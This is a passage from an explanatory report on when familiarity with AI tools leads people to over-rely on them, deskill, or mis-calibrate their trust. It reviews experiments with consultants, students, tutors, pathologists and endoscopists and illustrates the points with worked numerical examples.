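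The model also weights all mistakes equally. In 100 questions, someone who copies an AI that is right 95 percent of the time makes 5 mistakes, while someone who works alone and is right 60 percent of the time makes 40. Copying is the better choice unless the AI's mistakes are, on average, more than eight times as bad as the person's. They could be, if the person's mistakes are mostly clumsy sentences and the AI's are wrong figures that reach the donors.

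## When greater familiarity does harm, and what prevents it

Familiarity with AI does harm when it leads people to follow the AI on tasks they would do more accurately themselves, or when it makes them less able to notice its mistakes. Researchers have run large experiments on some of the conditions that make this likely, but the case for others still rests mostly on reasoning.

### Tasks that look like the ones AI does well

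A chatbot can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of this unevenness in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. The results first came out in September 2023. The experiment randomly assigned consultants to work with GPT-4, with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, or without AI.

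About half the consultants developed ideas for new products, a task that suited GPT-4. Those with AI finished 12.2 percent more of the tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better work. The other 373 got a brand strategy case that the researchers had chosen so that GPT-4 would fail. To solve it, they had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the AI processed the figures correctly but missed a critical clue in the interviews.

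| Brand strategy case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Because chance decided who got AI, the consultants who had it must have done worse on average than they would have done alone. This meets the strict definition of over-reliance, which few studies do. (The paper's abstract says that they were "19% less likely" to be correct. That is the gap in percentage points, and the relative drop is about 23 percent.)

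The consultants with the overview worked fastest, wrote the most coherent answers and were right least often. A manager who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred the group with the most wrong ones. But the gap in accuracy between the two AI groups, about 11 points, could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), so the overview may not have made things worse, though it clearly didn't protect anyone from mistakes. On the product tasks, consultants with the same overview did slightly better work, so people can learn to get more out of a tool without learning where it fails.

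The experiment did not compare consultants by how much they had used AI, and a short overview is a poor substitute for months of use. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, thinks heavy use is the remedy. He wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that people who don't use AI a lot won't know which tasks it fails at. Heavy use could plausibly teach them this if they find out about the failures, but a consultant who sent a client the wrong recommendation might not hear about it for a year, if ever.

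The percentages apply only to GPT-4 on one case, and a newer model might well find the clue in the interviews. But newer models still had weaknesses in consulting work in mid-2026. Mercor's *Best AI models for consulting associates (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the best model averaged 66.9 percent on 100 consulting tasks in the AI company's own benchmark. This score measures how well answers met a list of criteria, so it can't be compared with the 60 or 70 percent of consultants who solved the case. Models have improved since June, so they probably fail at fewer such tasks now.

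### Trust carried from one task to another

Someone who has seen a chatbot write a good thank-you letter may also trust it to add up the donations. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether trust carries over from one task to another. In the experiment, 240 Americans worked on three tasks with what looked like a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted it to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures.

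Each task had ten questions, and the order of the tasks varied by participant. For every question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. If they rated its accuracy 10 points higher (out of 100) at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Someone who finished a task believing the AI was right 90 percent of the time would therefore begin the next one expecting its accuracy to be about 18 to 26 points higher than someone who finished at 30 percent would.

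Part of this link may reflect personality, since some people rate everything highly. But when Biswas and colleagues left earlier beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's expectations. Personality can't explain that result, because the researchers had set the accuracy themselves.

Beliefs had a moderate effect on behaviour. By the paper's estimates, the extra optimism in the example would raise the chance of handing a question to the AI from 50 percent to about 60 percent. Conversely, people who came from the grammar task, where the AI was usually wrong, would tend to hand over too few of the picture questions, which it usually got right.

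Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust from one task to another as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system that does one task well may be more likely to do another well, and participants couldn't have known that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. Carrying some trust over is a reasonable first guess, but it becomes harmful when people don't correct it quickly enough.

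The researchers suggest that AI products should show their reliability for each kind of task, but they didn't test this. Users could also keep this record themselves. At the charity, a note that the chatbot got 48 of 50 dates right but only 11 of 20 totals would be more useful than a general impression that it is good.

### Mistakes that are rare or never come to light

People can learn about a tool's mistakes from experience only if they find out when it makes them. Even if they check carefully, they learn little when mistakes are rare. Suppose the man at the charity checks his first 30 drafts against the accounts and finds no errors. Even if one draft in 20 contained a wrong figure on average, he would have a 21 percent chance of getting 30 correct drafts in a row.

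The problem gets worse if he counts every draft he didn't check as a success, because the chatbot then seems more reliable the less he checks it. Suppose 4 drafts in 100 contain a wrong figure. If he checks half the drafts, he will find two mistakes on average and may conclude that the chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time. If that reassures him and he checks only a quarter of the next 100, he will find one mistake on average and think the chatbot has improved.

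In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people saw the right answer after every question, which is the best feedback possible. They still changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence.

For example, suppose a person expects the AI to be right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. It then gets only 3 of the next 10 right. By Bayes' rule, she should now expect it to be right 11 times out of 20, or 55 percent of the time. If she lowers her estimate by only half that much, she will still expect about 68 percent. A user who only occasionally learns the right answer would presumably correct a mistaken belief even more slowly.

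Feedback may have helped people override wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. But in ordinary work, somebody has to produce that feedback, for example by checking drafts picked at random, regardless of how trustworthy they look. If 4 in 100 drafts are wrong, it takes 74 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong draft. Few people would do that many on their own, but eight colleagues could do it by checking ten drafts each and sharing the results. They would also learn which kinds of figures to watch.

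### Tools that change after people have learned them

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the interface. What users have learned about the chatbot's mistakes may then be out of date. One reader in the study by Russell and colleagues had similarly outdated knowledge of the signs of AI writing.

Long experience with a tool can slow a user's adjustment to a change in its accuracy, even if the user keeps a perfect count. Suppose one user has seen 100 drafts, 95 of them correct, and another has seen 20, 19 of them correct. An update then lowers the tool's accuracy to 70 percent. Both users check the next 20 drafts and find 14 correct. The first user's overall count is now about 91 percent correct and the second's about 83 percent, so the more experienced user's count is further from the tool's new accuracy.

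| | Experienced user | Newer user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the update | 95 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| Correct after the update | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct overall | 91% | 82.5% |
| True rate after the update | 70% | 70% |

The experienced user overestimates the tool by 21 points and the newer user by 12.5. If they knew about the update, they could start a new count, and both would arrive at 70 percent. The harm therefore comes from long experience combined with an unnoticed change. A charity could reduce it by rechecking a batch of drafts whenever the supplier announces a new version.

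Old distrust may last even longer. A person who stopped using chatbots because one invented a source in 2023 gets no new evidence about them that might change their mind. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues did get such evidence, since they saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer themselves. The experiment also kept the AI's accuracy constant within each task, so it shows how slowly people correct a mistaken belief but not how they respond when an AI is updated.

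### Skills that weaken without practice

People often can't catch a mistake in an AI's answer unless they can do some of the work themselves. If they lose that ability because the AI does the work for them, its mistakes could become harder to spot.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups tried three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with a test of basic skill at the start, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

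| Test without AI | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI, so this excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI. In the second experiment, the researchers used the opening test to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

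The group without AI had had more practice by the time of the test, which explains the gap better than forgetting does, since people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Motivation may also have played a part, because pay didn't depend on right answers and people could skip a problem without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder afterwards.

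How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with access said they mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent for the group without AI. The 37 people who had access but said they never used it did best, solving 89 percent.

These groups had scored about the same in the opening test, but people chose how to use the AI, and the keener ones may have preferred hints. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone. A version of the AI designed to guide students partly reduced that harm.

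The final test came immediately after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The MIT Media Lab's four-week study of fake news covers a longer period. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that 67 people judged pairs of headlines and images, with and without a chatbot. They were 21 percent more accurate with its help. By the fourth week, their accuracy without it on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fake news, even as their performance declined.

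The study used only about 50 checked news items, and its participants came from the United States and Britain. MIT News mentions no comparison group that judged headlines for a month without AI. If there was none, boredom or harder items in the last week could explain some of the drop.

People also tended to do better on their own later when the chatbot asked guiding questions, although these conversations took more effort. This fits the results for hints in the fraction experiment.

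A study of colonoscopy suggests that trained doctors can be affected too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

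That is a fall of about a fifth in a measure that matters to patients. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients before and after were different people, and workloads or the choice of patients for AI may also have changed.

### Doing worse alone and relying too much

These three studies measured how well people work without AI after using it. Over-reliance is different because it happens while people have the AI's answer in front of them. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the AI had the correct solutions, so people who copied them were not accepting wrong output. A person can get worse at fractions and still answer every fraction problem correctly as long as the AI is available and right.

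The simple model of following advice shows how the two are connected. Suppose Anna, who is good at telling right advice from wrong, uses an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose her unaided score then drops by 15 points, as in the fake news study, but when she disagrees with the AI, she still follows its right advice and its wrong advice at the same rates as before.

| | Before | After |
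|---|---|---|
| Anna's score alone | 60% | 45% |
| Her score with the AI | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| Share of the AI's mistakes that she corrects | 54% | 40.5% |

Her score with the AI falls by only about 4 points, because the AI makes up for most of what she has lost. But she now corrects far fewer of its mistakes. If those mistakes are serious, as a wrong figure in a donor report might be, the small drop in her score understates the problem.

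The usual count of over-reliance would go down, because it includes only cases in which a person had the right answer and gave it up, and Anna now has fewer right answers to give up. Researchers who track over-reliance in long-term users should therefore also test those users without the AI, and count how many of the AI's mistakes end up in their finished work.

Anna's score with the AI would probably fall further than in the example, because someone who knows less about a subject may also find it harder to tell good advice from bad. The studies of unaided work don't test this, but the fake news study offers some support. The researchers classed a fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually went from judging for themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. They based that classification on a qualitative analysis, and MIT News doesn't say whether these people accepted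 more wrong answers.

### Teaching people how chatbots fail

If ordinary use teaches people little about a chatbot's mistakes, a course might teach them about those mistakes directly. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did students who had not attended. The analysis covers 116 students, 76 of whom had attended.

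Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the students didn't know that half the prompts left out important information. A student who used one of the flawed prompts unchanged would probably get a vague or incomplete answer.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
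| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group behaved differently, especially in asking follow-up questions, and did slightly better on the problems. Their answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI barely changed, so the questionnaire alone would have shown almost no effect from the workshop. Questionnaire scores also did not predict how students behaved or how well they did.

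The evidence that the workshop taught students to tell good prompts from bad is weaker. They distinguished the two better than the other group did, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and they may just have become more sceptical of suggestions in general. However, Clerc and colleagues found that the workshop students' judgments of the chatbot's answers depended more on whether the prompt had been good, which suggests some discernment.

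The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis leaves out another 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also did not teach students to check facts against other sources, which is what the man at the charity needs to do.

Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a more direct question and found that a short-term AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. The two findings are compatible, because a student can learn to ask a chatbot better questions and still believe its wrong answers.

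People who rate their own knowledge of AI highly are not necessarily more cautious. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire expected the AI to be slightly more accurate before they had seen it work, but they were not clearly more or less likely to let it answer for them.

### Experience in the subject

People who know a subject well should be harder to mislead about it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of just saying "good job". They made some judgments alone and others with an AI's verdict, which was right 80 percent of the time.

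| | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors were less likely to follow wrong verdicts, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Because the AI was usually right, they gained less than 1 point from it, while the crowd workers gained nearly 3. Anyone who had copied every verdict would have scored 80 percent. (The gap between the groups' overall scores with the AI could be due to chance, unlike the gaps in the last two rows.)

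These figures overstate how much the AI misled both groups. On the questions that the AI got wrong, tutors who hadn't seen its verdict were still wrong 51.6 percent of the time, and crowd workers 53.6 percent. Seeing the wrong verdicts therefore raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for crowd workers.

The tutors were no better than the crowd workers at the task itself, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of expertise. Their training may have given them more confidence in their own judgment without making it more accurate. They were also younger (22 on average, compared with 39), and age or familiarity with technology could explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues measured what people did rather than what they said they would do, but did not compare people with different amounts of AI experience.

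The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues were experts, and those with more years in the profession relied somewhat less on the AI. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a reliance score 0.06 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Pathologists who felt more confident working alone also moved slightly less towards the AI's advice.

Only two of the 28 pathologists had less than five years' experience, and 15 had more than fifteen years', so the result is weak evidence about beginners. It also combines movement towards good estimates with movement towards bad ones. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so a pathologist who always moved less towards its estimates would have avoided some mistakes and missed some corrections.

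That trade-off was close. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert sided with the AI against their own earlier view of whether a sample had enough tumour cells for DNA sequencing. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Relying less on the AI would have helped more experienced pathologists if they had avoided mainly the changes that introduced mistakes, but their lower average reliance doesn't show that they did.
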